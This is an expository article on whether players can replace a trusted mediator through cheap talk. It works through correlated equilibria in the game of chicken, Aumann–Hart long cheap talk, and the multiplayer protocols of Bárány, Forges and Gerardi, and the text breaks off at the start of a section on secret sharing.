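# Replacing a Mediator with Cheap Talk: Protocols, Punishments and Limits

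## What are cheap talk and a mediator?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people choose actions and each person's result depends on what everyone does. These people often do better with a mediator, a trusted outsider who hears what each person privately knows and advises each one separately. Cheap talk is conversation among the people themselves that doesn't directly affect anyone's result or commit anyone to an action. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have asked when cheap talk can do everything the mediator does.

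There are practical reasons to ask whether cheap talk can replace a mediator. Gerardi (2000), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, points out that a buyer and a seller usually bargain directly, with no third party to filter their messages. A machine could act as the mediator, but somebody impartial would have to program it, since the players would program it in their own favour. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, note that three companies can hire an auditing firm as their mediator, but groups that form and dissolve quickly on the internet may not have time to hire one, or may not know anyone they all trust.

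### The game of chicken

A normal-form game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes the outcome. All players choose at the same time, and each tries to maximize their own average payoff.

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The first number in each cell below is the first driver's payoff.

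| | Second driver yields | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that nobody gains by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. If both drivers yield, each gets 6, but this is not an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to yield can get 7 by daring. Chicken has two equilibria without randomness, in which one driver dares and the other yields. In its third equilibrium, which is mixed, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Yielding then gives an expected payoff of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and daring gives 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, so each driver is willing to randomize. Because the drivers randomize independently, they both dare and crash one time in nine.

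### Cheap talk

Suppose the drivers can talk before they race. Their talk is cheap if sending a message doesn't directly affect payoffs, no message limits what its sender may do afterwards, and no court or other outsider can check whether it was true. A driver may promise to yield and then dare. Payoffs depend only on the drivers' actions, so the table above still applies after any conversation.

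Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Speakers who are ignored have no reason to choose their words carefully, so listeners have no reason to pay attention. Wolitzky also distinguishes cheap talk from stronger forms of communication, in which a listener can commit in advance to a rule for reacting to messages, a speaker can commit to a disclosure policy, or a speaker can present hard evidence that a liar could not produce.

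The drivers can still agree to toss a coin that both see, with the first driver daring on heads and the second on tails. Nothing enforces the agreement, but both will keep it because the actions it assigns after either result form a Nash equilibrium. They never crash, and each gets 4.5 on average, slightly less than in the mixed equilibrium. In a similar two-player game that Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* takes from earlier work, the coin gives each player 3 on average, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

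Players who coordinate using a coin they can both see can only randomize among Nash equilibria, because both see the full result and so each knows which equilibrium the other is about to play. In chicken, no lottery over the three equilibria gives both drivers an expected payoff above 14/3.

### What a mediator adds

Now suppose a mediator draws one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3: both drivers yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. The mediator privately tells each driver only that driver's own action. The advice is not binding, so the plan works only if both drivers want to follow it.

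A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other driver heard "yield". Daring brings 7 and yielding would bring 6, so the driver dares. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other driver is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding brings ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, and daring would bring ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5, so the driver yields. On average each driver gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than the 14/3 of the mixed equilibrium and more than any public coin could give to both.

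The whole gain depends on a driver who hears "yield" not knowing what the other heard. If that driver could find out that the other had also heard "yield", they would dare and take 7, and the outcome with 6 for each would disappear. The mediator therefore has to coordinate the drivers without telling either one what the other was told.

The idea goes back to a 1974 article by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, retell one of its examples, a game of chicken in which each player has an extra action that neither uses. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether it picked A, and dares if it did and yields if it didn't. The second player does the same with C. Nobody gives advice in this version, but the probabilities of the outcomes are the same as with the mediator.

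A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles (an action profile lists one action for each player) such that each player, knowing only their own part, wants to play it. To write the condition down, let q(a) be the probability of the profile a, let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff there, and let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of everyone except i. Then q is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every action aᵢ that i may hear and every alternative bᵢ,

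Σ q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the possible a₋ᵢ. In chicken, for the advice to yield, the left side is 1/3 × (6 − 7) + 1/3 × (2 − 0) = 1/3. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, derives these inequalities by conditioning on the advice. Dividing by the total probability of hearing "yield", which is 2/3, turns the terms into the driver's expected payoffs after hearing it, and the result, ½, is just the gap between 4 and 3.5.

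Since the inequalities are linear, we can find the best correlated equilibrium by maximising a linear function, which is much easier than searching through every possible conversation. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to yield with probability w and splits the remaining probability evenly between the two outcomes in which only one yields. A driver told to yield has no reason to disobey if 6w + (1 − w) ≥ 7w, which means w can be at most ½. Each driver's average payoff is 4.5 + 1.5w, so the best choice is w = ½, which gives 5.25. The equal lottery is the easiest case to check, but it gives only 5.

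Aumann also proved that a correlated equilibrium can arise without a mediator. If the players start from the same prior beliefs and each always maximises their expected payoff given what they know, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. The players need private information that is correlated in the right way. A mediator can supply it, and the hope behind cheap talk is that the players can produce it themselves.

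People seem to follow advice when it is in their interest. Forges and Ray review laboratory experiments with chicken and similar games. In one, by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich, subjects playing chicken followed about 75% of recommendations from a correlated equilibrium, but only 53% of recommendations that were not in their interest to follow. Forges and Ray warn that the subjects' reasons are hard to disentangle. The experiments also test whether people follow a device's recommendations rather than whether they can produce good ones by talking, which is harder.

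### Private information

In many situations, each player also knows something about themselves that the others do not, which game theorists call the player's type. A game with private information, or Bayesian game, starts with a chance move that assigns the types according to probabilities that everyone knows. Each player sees only their own type, and payoffs may depend on all the types as well as on the actions. A mediator in such a game first asks the players to report their types, and they may lie.

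Chicken shows the difficulty once the first driver has a type. With probability 3/4 this driver is ordinary and has the payoffs above. With probability 1/4 the driver is reckless and gets 3 instead of 0 from a crash, so daring is always better than yielding. If the mediator advises the second driver to yield whenever the first reports being reckless, an ordinary driver will claim to be reckless, dare, and get 7 instead of 5.

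A subtler plan works, in which the mediator uses the equal lottery from before if the first driver reports being ordinary. If the first driver reports being reckless, the mediator advises that driver to dare, and advises the second to yield with probability 0.7 and to dare with probability 0.3. An ordinary driver who lies now gets 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 by daring or 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 by yielding, both less than the 5 from telling the truth. A reckless driver gets 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 by telling the truth and about 5.67 by posing as ordinary. The second driver also does best by obeying. When told to dare, the second driver gets about 5.4 by daring and 5.1 by yielding, and when told to yield, about 3.5 by yielding and 2.6 by daring.

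The second driver must not learn the report. A driver who knew that the other was reckless would always yield, and the ordinary type would again be tempted to lie. Secrecy therefore supports honest reporting as well as obedience, but it also means that a reckless driver and an obedient second driver sometimes crash.

A plan like this is a communication equilibrium. Let q(a | t) be the probability that the mediator advises the profile a after the reports t, and let p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) be what player i, whose type is tᵢ, believes about the others' types. The plan q is a communication equilibrium if

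Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) q(a | t₋ᵢ, tᵢ) uᵢ(t, a) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) q(a | t₋ᵢ, tᵢ′) uᵢ(t, (a₋ᵢ, δ(aᵢ)))

for every player i, every true type tᵢ, every type tᵢ′ that i might report instead, and every rule δ that turns advice into some other action. Both sums run over the others' types and over all action profiles. The left side is the payoff from being honest and obedient. The right side covers lying, disobeying, and doing both together, as the ordinary driver does who claims to be reckless and then yields against the mediator's advice. In the words of Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, no player expects to gain "by manipulating his reports or actions".

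When no player has private information, the condition for communication equilibrium reduces to that of correlated equilibrium. When players do have private information, the two differ. Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, explains that players only receive messages in a correlated equilibrium, while in a communication equilibrium they also send reports, which must be truthful.

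### Why honest reports and obeyed advice are enough

Players can communicate in many ways, with or without a mediator. The revelation principle, which Gerardi credits to work by Roger Myerson in 1982 and Françoise Forges in 1986, lets the analyst ignore nearly all of them. Any outcome that the players can reach in a Nash equilibrium with any system of communication can also be reached in a communication equilibrium, in which each player reports their type truthfully to a mediator and follows the mediator's advice.

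The argument is that a mediator can simulate any Nash equilibrium of any communication system. The mediator asks each player for their type, privately works out what each of them would have said, heard and finally done in that equilibrium, and advises each player to take the resulting action. In Aumann's example, the mediator's plain "yield" or "dare" replaces the device's A, B and C. If a player could gain by lying to the mediator about their type, they could have gained in the original system by behaving as if they had the type they claimed. If a player could gain by disobeying the advice, they could have gained by choosing a different action at the end of the original conversation. Either would contradict the assumption that the original behaviour was an equilibrium.

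Talk among the players is one of the systems that the principle covers, so cheap talk can achieve only outcomes that a mediator can also achieve. The open question is how many of the mediator's outcomes the players can reach by talking. The principle holds for Nash equilibrium, but Gerardi gives a three-player game in which it fails for sequential equilibrium, a stricter notion that requires players to act optimally even after somebody has deviated. In that game, some combinations of types never occur, and the mediator has to accept two more messages from each informed player than that player has types.

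### Three games, and what it means to implement

Comparing a mediator with cheap talk involves three games. The underlying game specifies the actions and payoffs, as the table for chicken does. In the mediator game, the players exchange private messages with a mediator before playing the underlying game. In the cheap-talk game, they exchange messages only with one another before playing it. The payoffs are the same in all three games because they depend only on types and actions, not on messages.

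Abraham and colleagues say that one strategy profile implements another if, for every combination of types, both produce the same probabilities over action profiles. To implement the mediator's plan in chicken, a conversation must lead to each of the three outcomes one time in three. A different mixture of outcomes would not implement the plan, even if it also gave each driver an average payoff of 5.

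The players' behaviour in the conversation must itself be an equilibrium. Some protocols achieve only ε-implementation, where a player can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. Implementation requires only that an equilibrium that reproduces the mediator's outcome exists. The cheap-talk game still has its babbling equilibrium, and the players may settle on that one instead.

### What a conversation has to do

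A conversation that replaces the mediator must draw a joint lottery that no player controls and leave each player knowing their own advice but not the others'. It must also let the outcome depend on the players' types without revealing them, and give nobody a reason to cheat along the way. Computer scientists study the problem of keeping types private as secure multiparty computation, in which people who each hold a secret number want to compute a function of all the numbers while learning nothing beyond its value. That field has traditionally worried about malicious participants who will do anything to spoil the result, while economists worry about participants who cheat only when they gain from it.

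Gerardi uses a small construction to show how people can run a lottery by talking, without learning its outcome. In the version for chicken, two helpers, Ann and Bob, want to give the second driver the advice the mediator would have given.

1. Ann secretly picks two random reshufflings of the three outcomes, σ and α. Bob secretly picks one of the three outcomes, x. The outcome that counts is σ(x), and nobody knows it, because Ann does not know x and Bob does not know σ.
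2. Ann sends Bob only the combined reshuffling, σ followed by α. Because α is random, this gives Bob no information about σ.
3. Bob applies the combined reshuffling to x and passes the result to the driver. It works as a code name for the chosen outcome.
4. Ann sends the driver a table that lists, for each code name, the driver's own action in the outcome behind it.

The driver looks up the code name and finds "yield" or "dare". Two of the three code names lead to "yield", and the driver cannot tell which of them means that the other driver yields too. The driver is therefore exactly as uncertain about the other driver's move as after hearing the mediator's advice.

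The protocol works only if Ann and Bob follow the instructions. If Bob prefers a different outcome, he can pass on a different code name, and the driver can't tell. Much of the research on cheap talk is about preventing this kind of cheating. Several people can send the same message, so that one liar is outvoted, or the other players can threaten a cheat with a punishment strategy, meaning actions in the underlying game that leave the cheat worse off than in the equilibrium.

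### What the players can rely on when they talk

Whether such remedies work depends on how the players can communicate, and authors who seem to disagree have often just assumed different means of communication. Some protocols need private channels. The code above is useless if the driver overhears what Ann tells Bob, since the driver could then combine the pieces. Other protocols need broadcast, which means that everyone receives the same message and knows that the others have too. Over private channels alone, a cheat can tell one player one thing and another player the opposite.

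Two drivers without a coin can replace it by each announcing 0 or 1 at the same moment. The first driver dares if the numbers match, and the second dares if they differ. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot shift the odds. Gerardi uses a version of this procedure, called a jointly controlled lottery. The announcements must be simultaneous because if the drivers spoke in turn, the last to speak would decide the result.

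Most protocols also assume that communication proceeds in rounds and that every message arrives before the next round begins. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) examines what happens when messages can take arbitrarily long. A player who deliberately keeps silent then looks just like one whose message is late, so players can hold back for a while without getting caught. Economists also usually assume that everyone knows when the talking stops and that all players then act at once, which Abraham and colleagues reject as too strong to put into practice. An early protocol by the mathematician Imre Bárány requires that players can publicly verify past messages, whereas Gerardi's works with spoken messages.

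Abraham and colleagues also vary other conditions, including the number of players, whether the players know one another's payoffs, and whether they can use cryptography. They concede that players without a mediator must still trust that nobody can intercept their private messages, and in some cases must also trust a public-key infrastructure, the system that ties cryptographic keys to their owners. Abraham and colleagues think many people would find these easier to trust, and easier to work with, than an intermediary.

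## Why can two players not replace a mediator by talking?

When two players talk, both know the whole conversation. The mediator in chicken was useful because neither driver knew what the other had been told, and two players can't create that kind of private advice by exchanging messages.

### Both players know every message

Suppose two players in a game without private information can talk for as long as they like, and let h be the complete list of their messages. Suppose also that their behaviour during and after the talk is a Nash equilibrium of the cheap-talk game.

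Each player may have tossed private coins during the talk and may use the results again when choosing an action. Given h, however, the first player's coins provide no further information about the second player's action. Every message depends only on the speaker's own coins and on earlier messages, which both players know. So h restricts each player's coins separately, and any results for one player that fit h are compatible with any results for the other that fit h. Since the coins were independent before the talk, they are still independent given h, and so are the actions that depend on them.

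Once the talk is over, the first player's action can't affect the second's. If the first player had a better reply after some conversation h that occurs with positive probability, they could say the same things, switch to that reply at the end, and gain. This can't happen in equilibrium, and the same holds for the second player. So after each such h, the players' independent actions are best replies to each other and form a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

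Different conversations may lead to different Nash equilibria, so the expected payoffs from talking are averages of Nash payoffs, weighted by how likely each conversation is. Vida and Forges (2011) state in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* that talk can't produce outcomes outside the convex hull of the Nash outcomes, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

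The Nash equilibria of chicken have payoffs (7, 2), (2, 7) and (14/3, 14/3). The payoffs sum to 9 in the two equilibria without randomness and to 28/3, about 9.33, in the mixed one, so the drivers cannot get more than 28/3 in total by talking. The mediator's equal lottery gives them a total of 10, and the best mediated plan gives 10.5.

A direct calculation also shows why talking fails. Suppose that after some conversation the first driver yields with probability a and the second, independently, with probability b. They crash with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), which is zero only if one of them is certain to yield. The other driver, having heard the same conversation, knows this and dares. So if the drivers never crash, they never both yield, whereas under the mediator's lottery both yield one time in three.

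The trick that Ann and Bob used in Gerardi's construction doesn't help, because the two drivers would have to play Ann's and Bob's parts themselves. Say the first driver takes Ann's part and chooses the reshufflings, and the second takes Bob's. The second driver can look up the code name and learn only their own action. But the first driver needs an action too, and would learn the full outcome from the code name because this driver knows both reshufflings. The first driver could instead send a list of the code names that mean "I yield" and ask whether the chosen one is on it, but then the second driver would know the first driver's action.

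### The jointly controlled lottery

Talk can still produce every average of Nash equilibria. The drivers do it with a jointly controlled lottery, in which both announce 0 or 1 at the same moment. The first driver dares if the numbers match, and the second dares if they differ. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) traces the method to 1968 work by Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns.

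Neither driver can shift the odds alone. If the first driver cheats by picking 1 with probability r while the second picks fairly, the numbers still match with probability r × ½ + (1 − r) × ½ = ½. Refusing to speak doesn't help either, because the drivers can agree to count silence as 0. Each driver's average payoff is 4.5.

The drivers can get other odds by choosing from a larger range of numbers. For the first driver to dare four times in five, each announces a number from 0 to 4, and the first driver yields only if the sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The first driver then averages 6 and the second 3. So two players without private information can do exactly as much by talking as they could with a coin that both can see.

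### Long conversations with one informed player

If one player has private information, talk can also transmit it. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) showed that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even though only that player has anything to reveal.

For example, suppose an expert is of type 1 or type 2 with equal probability. A decision-maker picks one of five numbers and wants the one closest to the probability that the expert is of type 1.

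| Decision | Expert of type 1 gets | Expert of type 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| ¼ | 2 | 2 |
| ½ | 0 | 0 |
| ¾ | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | −10 |

Without talk, the decision-maker picks ½, and both types get 0. If the expert honestly announces the type, type 1 gets 4 and type 2 gets 0.

No single message can give both types a payoff of 2. The decision-maker's belief starts at ½ and still averages ½ after the message, so some message must leave it at ½ or higher. If that message leaves any doubt, both types sometimes send it, and the decision-maker replies with ½, ¾, 1 or a mixture of neighbouring numbers. To give type 1 a payoff of 2, the mixture must put at least half its weight on 1, and type 2 then gets −3 or less. If the message leaves no doubt, type 1 gets 4 from it and won't send any message that gives it less, so type 2 is revealed and gets 0.

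A longer conversation gives both types 2.

1. The expert says "low" or "high". Type 1 says "low" with probability ¼, and type 2 with probability ¾. After "low" the decision-maker's belief in type 1 is ¼, the decision is ¼, and both types get 2.
2. After "high" the belief is ¾, and the two run a jointly controlled lottery with even odds.
3. On one result they stop talking, and the decision ¾ gives type 1 nothing and type 2 a payoff of 4. On the other result the expert reveals the type, which gives type 1 a payoff of 4 and type 2 nothing.

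Each type expects 2 after either "high" or "low", so it is willing to randomize as the plan requires. Neither way of continuing after "high" would be enough by itself to make every type willing.

Aumann and Hart's general result uses the same two kinds of step. When the informed player sends a revealing message, the listener's belief changes but the informed player's expected payoff doesn't, because a player who sometimes sends each of two messages must be indifferent between them. In a lottery, the belief stays fixed and the payoffs change. A payoff is reachable exactly when some chain of these steps, which Aumann and Hart call a dimartingale, starts from it and ends where the players can stop talking and play an equilibrium. Some chains have no maximum length. Forges recalls a 1990 example in which every type of job candidate does much better talking to an employer with no deadline than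 with any deadline, although the talk always ends.

### Why a gap remains

In each of these chains, the informed player chooses the message the listener hears and must be willing to send it. A mediator removes that constraint. Forges illustrates this with a game by Andrés Salamanca, in which an expert knows which of two states holds and a decision-maker chooses among A, B, C and D. In both states the expert gets 3 from C, 2 from A, 1 from D and 0 from B. The decision-maker prefers A if the probability of state 1 is below ¼, B if it is between ¼ and ½, C between ½ and ¾, and D above ¾. The probability starts at 2/5, so without talk the decision-maker chooses B.

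The expert can get a payoff of at most 2 by talking, however long the conversation, but gets 2.5 with a mediator. If the expert reports state 1, the mediator recommends C with probability ¾ and D with probability ¼. If the expert reports state 2, the mediator recommends A or C with equal probability. Either report gives the expert an expected payoff of 2.5, so the expert has no reason to lie, and the decision-maker is willing to follow each recommendation. The expert can't carry out this plan by talking, because an expert who knew which words led to C would never say the words that led to D.

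If both players have private information, it also matters who learns what first. Amitai (1996), in *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, extended the analysis to this case and found that even the number of available messages matters. With one informed player, two possible messages are enough, since players can send anything longer as a sequence of the two. In Amitai's example with two informed players, each has one of three equally likely types, and both get 1 if each player's action matches the other's type. If the two types are the same, a player who matches the other's type while misleading the other into a mistake gets 3, and the other loses 3. If the types differ, any mistake gives both 0.

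With three possible messages, the players announce their types at the same moment. A player who lies gets 3 one time in three and 0 otherwise, an average of 1, which is no better than honesty. With two possible messages, the announcement takes several rounds, and one player learns something about the other's type before fully revealing their own. Once a player thinks the probability that the types are the same is above one third, lying gives them more than 1 on average. Amitai proves that no conversation with two messages, however long, gives both players 1, and that for every number n some game has an equilibrium that requires at least n messages.

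A mediator avoids this race. In an example by Vida and Forges, each player holds a secret 0 or 1, and both want to know whether the sum is even or odd. Each gets 3 if both act on the right answer and 0 if both are wrong. If only one is right, that player gets 6 and the other gets −2. Each player also has a password for their own number, which the other player can check. The mediator collects the numbers and passwords, gives both players the answer if the passwords are correct, and otherwise gives random advice. A liar has a one in four chance of guessing the right password, and gets 6 if the guess is right and 1.75 on average if it is wrong. Lying therefore gives about 2.81 on average, less than the 3 from honesty.

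In plain talk, the listener can also spot a wrong password, but by then the liar has heard the listener's number and it is too late to punish them. If the listener acts at random, a player who doesn't know the answer gets only 1.75, but one who knows it gets 4.5.

### Sealed envelopes and urns

Two players face this limit because whoever hears a message knows its content. Ben-Porath (1998), in *Correlation Without Mediation*, avoids the limit by adding physical devices such as urns, which let players handle information without reading it. A simple version with envelopes works for the game of chicken.

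1. The first driver prepares two boxes. Each holds three pairs of sealed envelopes, one pair for each outcome of the mediator's lottery. In each pair, one envelope contains the first driver's action and the other contains the second driver's.
2. The second driver chooses one box, and the drivers open everything in it to check the contents.
3. The second driver shuffles the pairs in the other box where the first driver can't follow them, and draws one pair.
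4. Each driver opens only their own envelope from that pair. They destroy the rest unopened.

The first driver knows what went into the box but not which pair came out, and the second knows which pair came out but not what is in it. If the first driver cheats by filling one box with pairs that all read "first dares, second yields", the second driver opens that box half the time, and they then play the Nash equilibrium that gives the first driver 2. Otherwise the first driver gets 7. Cheating therefore gives an average of 4.5, less than the 5 from honest play.

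Ben-Porath's theorem covers correlated equilibria with rational probabilities, in games where each player has at least two different Nash payoffs and gets more from the correlated equilibrium than from their worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken meets all these conditions. The probabilities must be rational because an urn holds a whole number of balls, and a player's worst Nash equilibrium serves as a punishment that the players are willing to carry out. The theorem establishes virtual implementation, which means that the players can get as close as they like to the intended probabilities in a sequential equilibrium. *Communication in Games of Incomplete Information* (Krishna, 2004) gives a related result for two players with private information, covering mediated plans that improve on a Nash equilibrium.

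Besides cheap talk, these procedures use an object whose contents stay hidden until the players choose to open it, and seals that both players can inspect. Two people talking by telephone have neither, though cryptography can imitate both if the players' computing power is limited.

### Private signals before the talk

Vida and Forges keep the talk plain but let each player first privately observe a signal that is unrelated to types or payoffs but correlated with the other player's signal. In a game without private information, this solves the problem, because the signals can serve as the mediator's advice. With private information, the players still have to talk, and the signals determine what their words mean.

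In Salamanca's game, two words, "left" and "right", are enough. A device sends each player a signal. The expert's signal is an instruction either to say "right" in state 1 and "left" in state 2, or to say "right" in both. The decision-maker's signal is an instruction either to answer "left" with A and "right" with C, or to answer "left" with A and "right" with D. The device picks the combinations of signals as follows.

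| | "Right" leads to C | "Right" leads to D |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reveals the state | ¼ | ¼ |
| Expert always says "right" | ½ | 0 |

In state 1 the result is C three times in four and D otherwise, and in state 2 it is A or C with equal probability, exactly as with the mediator. An expert with the revealing instruction expects 2 from either "right" or "left", and so is willing to obey. The expert doesn't know how the decision-maker will understand "right", and plain talk can't produce that uncertainty.

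When both players have private information, one message each is no longer enough. The protocol then hides from the players which round of talk counts.

1. Before the talk, the device secretly picks the round that counts. For every round and every combination of types, it prepares a pair of actions, drawn from the mediator's plan in the round that counts and at random in all the others. It encrypts each player's action and gives the encrypted version, with a password, to the other player.
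2. In the first round, the players announce their types in codes that the device has given them, so neither learns the other's type.
3. In each later round, they simultaneously exchange the encrypted actions and passwords, together with labels that match only in the round that counts. If the labels match, each player decodes their own action and plays it. Otherwise they go on.
4. If a password is wrong, the honest player stops the talk and punishes the cheat in the underlying game.

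A player who sends a false message doesn't know whether the round counts, and in most rounds gets caught before learning anything. Suppose each round of the game with the secret numbers counts with probability ¼. A player who cheats then has an expected payoff of at most ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 1.75, again about 2.81, plus a negligible amount for the chance of guessing a long password.

The talk can't have a fixed last round. If it did, one player would sometimes depend on the other's final message to learn the answer. The other could send nonsense, read the incoming message, and be the only one to know the answer. Vida and Forges prove that their protocol, which has no fixed last round, still ends with probability one and reproduces every communication equilibrium in which each type of each player gets strictly more than the payoff the opponent could hold them to. If the players may also use sealed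 envelopes, four rounds are enough.

Vida and Forges themselves raise the objection that they have replaced one mediator with another. They answer that the usual mediator learns everybody's private information, while their device receives none of it. This helps players who worry about confidentiality, but not two players who have no source of correlated signals, because they can't produce such signals by talking.

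A simpler device may be easier to trust. *A Detail-free Mediator and the 3 Player Case* describes one that stays the same for every two-player game and every correlated equilibrium, so nobody can corrupt it by tailoring its advice. One such device lets each player privately enter 0 or 1, and announces 1 if both entered 1 and 0 otherwise. After a 0, a player who entered 1 knows that the other entered 0, but a player who entered 0 can't tell what the other entered. If both choose at random and start again whenever they hear 1, the three remaining combinations are equally likely. With 1 as "dare" and 0 as "yield", this is the mediator's lottery in chicken. A driver could cheat by always entering 1, so this step alone isn't a complete protocol, and in the full construction the players go on to a plain conversation. With three players, one of them can replace the device if players can invite one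 another to listen in on a private conversation.

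## How do four or more players replace a mediator without threats?

When only two players talk, both know everything that was said. In a larger group, two players can share a secret that the others don't know. Bárány's 1992 paper *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* proves that four or more players can use such secrets to replace the mediator, which Bárány calls "fortune".

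Bárány had already worked on a similar problem with Füredi. In *Mental Poker with Three or More Players* (1983), they asked how people who can communicate only by telephone could deal a fair hand of cards. One of their methods lets two players find out whether they hold a card in common. The two agree on a secret renaming of all the cards, and each sends their renamed hand to a third player, who can see whether the lists overlap but not which cards they contain.

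### Bárány's protocol

The protocol for four players hides outcomes in the same way. It starts from a list of equally likely outcomes. For the mediator's equal lottery in chicken, the list is A (both drivers yield), B (only the first yields) and C (only the second yields). If the probabilities were ½, ¼ and ¼, the list would have four entries, two of them for the same outcome.

Suppose players 1 and 2 are the drivers, and players 3 and 4 don't drive but care about the result. *Correlation with Forwarding* (Chen, 2023) retells an example of Bárány's in which a bystander gains only if the drivers crash. A bystander who alone passed on the advice could tell both drivers to dare. Neither would notice, because each is sometimes told to dare. The protocol must therefore prevent any single player from changing a message unnoticed.

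*Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) describes a version of the protocol that runs in stages. In the first stage, pairs of players agree on secrets.

| Secret | Players who know it |
|---|---|
| The start, a random entry from the list | 2 and 4 |
| R, a random reshuffling of the list | 1 and 3 |
| Code for player 1's advice | 3 and 4 |
| Code for player 2's advice | 1 and 4 |
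| Code for player 3's advice | 1 and 2 |
| Code for player 4's advice | 2 and 3 |

The outcome that counts is the one R moves the start to. No player knows this outcome, because no player knows both R and the start. Two players must know R and two others must know the start, so that two players can vouch for every later message, which requires at least four players.

Player 2 knows the start and needs the rule "apply R, then the code". Only player 1 knows both halves of that rule, and a single sender could lie, so the players send it in two pieces.

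1. Players 1, 3 and 4 agree on another random reshuffling, M, which player 2 doesn't know.
2. Players 1 and 3 each send player 2 the rule "apply R, then undo M".
3. Players 1 and 4 each send player 2 the rule "apply M, then the code".
4. Player 2 applies the two rules in turn to the start. M cancels out, and the result is a code name for the outcome that counts.
5. Players 1 and 4 each send player 2 a table that gives player 2's own action for every code name.

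Suppose the start is A, and R moves A to C, B to A and C to B. The players must then play outcome C, in which only player 2 yields. Let M swap B and C, and let the code be 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The rule from players 1 and 3 turns A into B, and the rule from players 1 and 4 turns B into 1. In the table, 1 and 2 mean "yield" and 3 means "dare". Player 2 therefore yields, but doesn't know whether 1 stands for A or C, and so doesn't know what player 1 will do.

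Player 1 knows R but not the start. Players 2 and 4 send player 1 a disguised version of the start, and players 2 and 3 send a rule that removes the disguise and applies R and the code.

No player gains by choosing a secret nonrandomly. If player 2 always picks A as the start, the outcome is still random because player 1 picked R at random. Once the secrets are set, two senders send each message to its receiver. If one of them lies, the two versions differ, and the receiver immediately knows that one sender lied.

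### What happens to a liar

A player who receives two conflicting messages doesn't know which sender lied. Gerardi explains that in Bárány's protocol the receiver stops the talk and reports the conflict. The players then publicly check the record of past messages, identify the liar, and hold that player to the lowest payoff they can. They do the same to anyone who raises a false alarm.

So Bárány's protocol does contain a threat, but one that is available in every game. The other three can draw their own parts of the correlated equilibrium among themselves and leave the liar without advice. The liar then has to pick an action knowing only the overall probabilities of the others' actions. The liar can't expect more than the equilibrium payoff this way, because in equilibrium a player who receives advice gains nothing by ignoring it and taking that same action. In chicken, a driver without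 advice faces an opponent who yields two times in three, and expects 14/3 from either action instead of the equilibrium payoff of 5.

Gerardi objects that the players may not want to carry out such a threat, and that a receiver who spots a lie may prefer to keep quiet about it. With five players, he avoids threats by having three players send each message. The receiver believes the majority, so a single liar has no effect. With only four players, the three senders and the receiver would be the whole group, so everyone would know every message. A fifth player makes secrets possible. The outcome still can't depend on only a start and a reshuffling, because if three of the five players knew each of these, at least one player would know both. Gerardi's outcome depends on four random choices instead.

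Laclau and colleagues also found a way for four players to do without threats. Their players run eleven versions of the protocol side by side. In one version, everybody talks to everybody. In six others, one for each pair of players, the two members of that pair never talk to each other directly. In the last four, one for each player, that player sends no messages. As long as one of the first seven versions shows no sign of a lie, the players follow its advice. If all seven show signs of a lie, the players report what they sent and received in them. Either a liar who won't confess then contradicts at least two of the others, or the reports show who lied. The players then follow the advice from the version in which the liar sent nothing, so the liar gets the same expected payoff as an honest player.

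### Forges's universal mechanism

Bárány's protocol produces advice, but the players also need a way to report their types. Forges (1990) solved this in *Universal Mechanisms* for all games with private information and at least four players.

As Gerardi describes it, the mechanism starts like the two-player protocol of Vida and Forges, with a device that sends each player a private signal and receives no messages from them. The players then exchange public and private messages and act. They can replace the device with Bárány's protocol, which can draw such signals. In Forges's original version, the players talk both before and after they learn their types. Gerardi later showed that talking only after is enough.

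Forges calls the mechanism universal because the rules of the conversation don't depend on the game or on the outcome the players want. They are the same whether the players are bargaining over a price or racing towards each other. Payoffs affect only what the players choose to say. As with the detail-free device for two players, nobody can tailor the rules to favour a particular result.

Because this fixed conversation is universal, the players can use it to reach any outcome that they could reach with another system of communication. They need only finitely many different messages.

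### Splitting a secret into shares

Computer scientists reached the same minimum of four players with a different method, which handles types and advice together. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson published the basic method in 1988, building on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* adapts their method to games.

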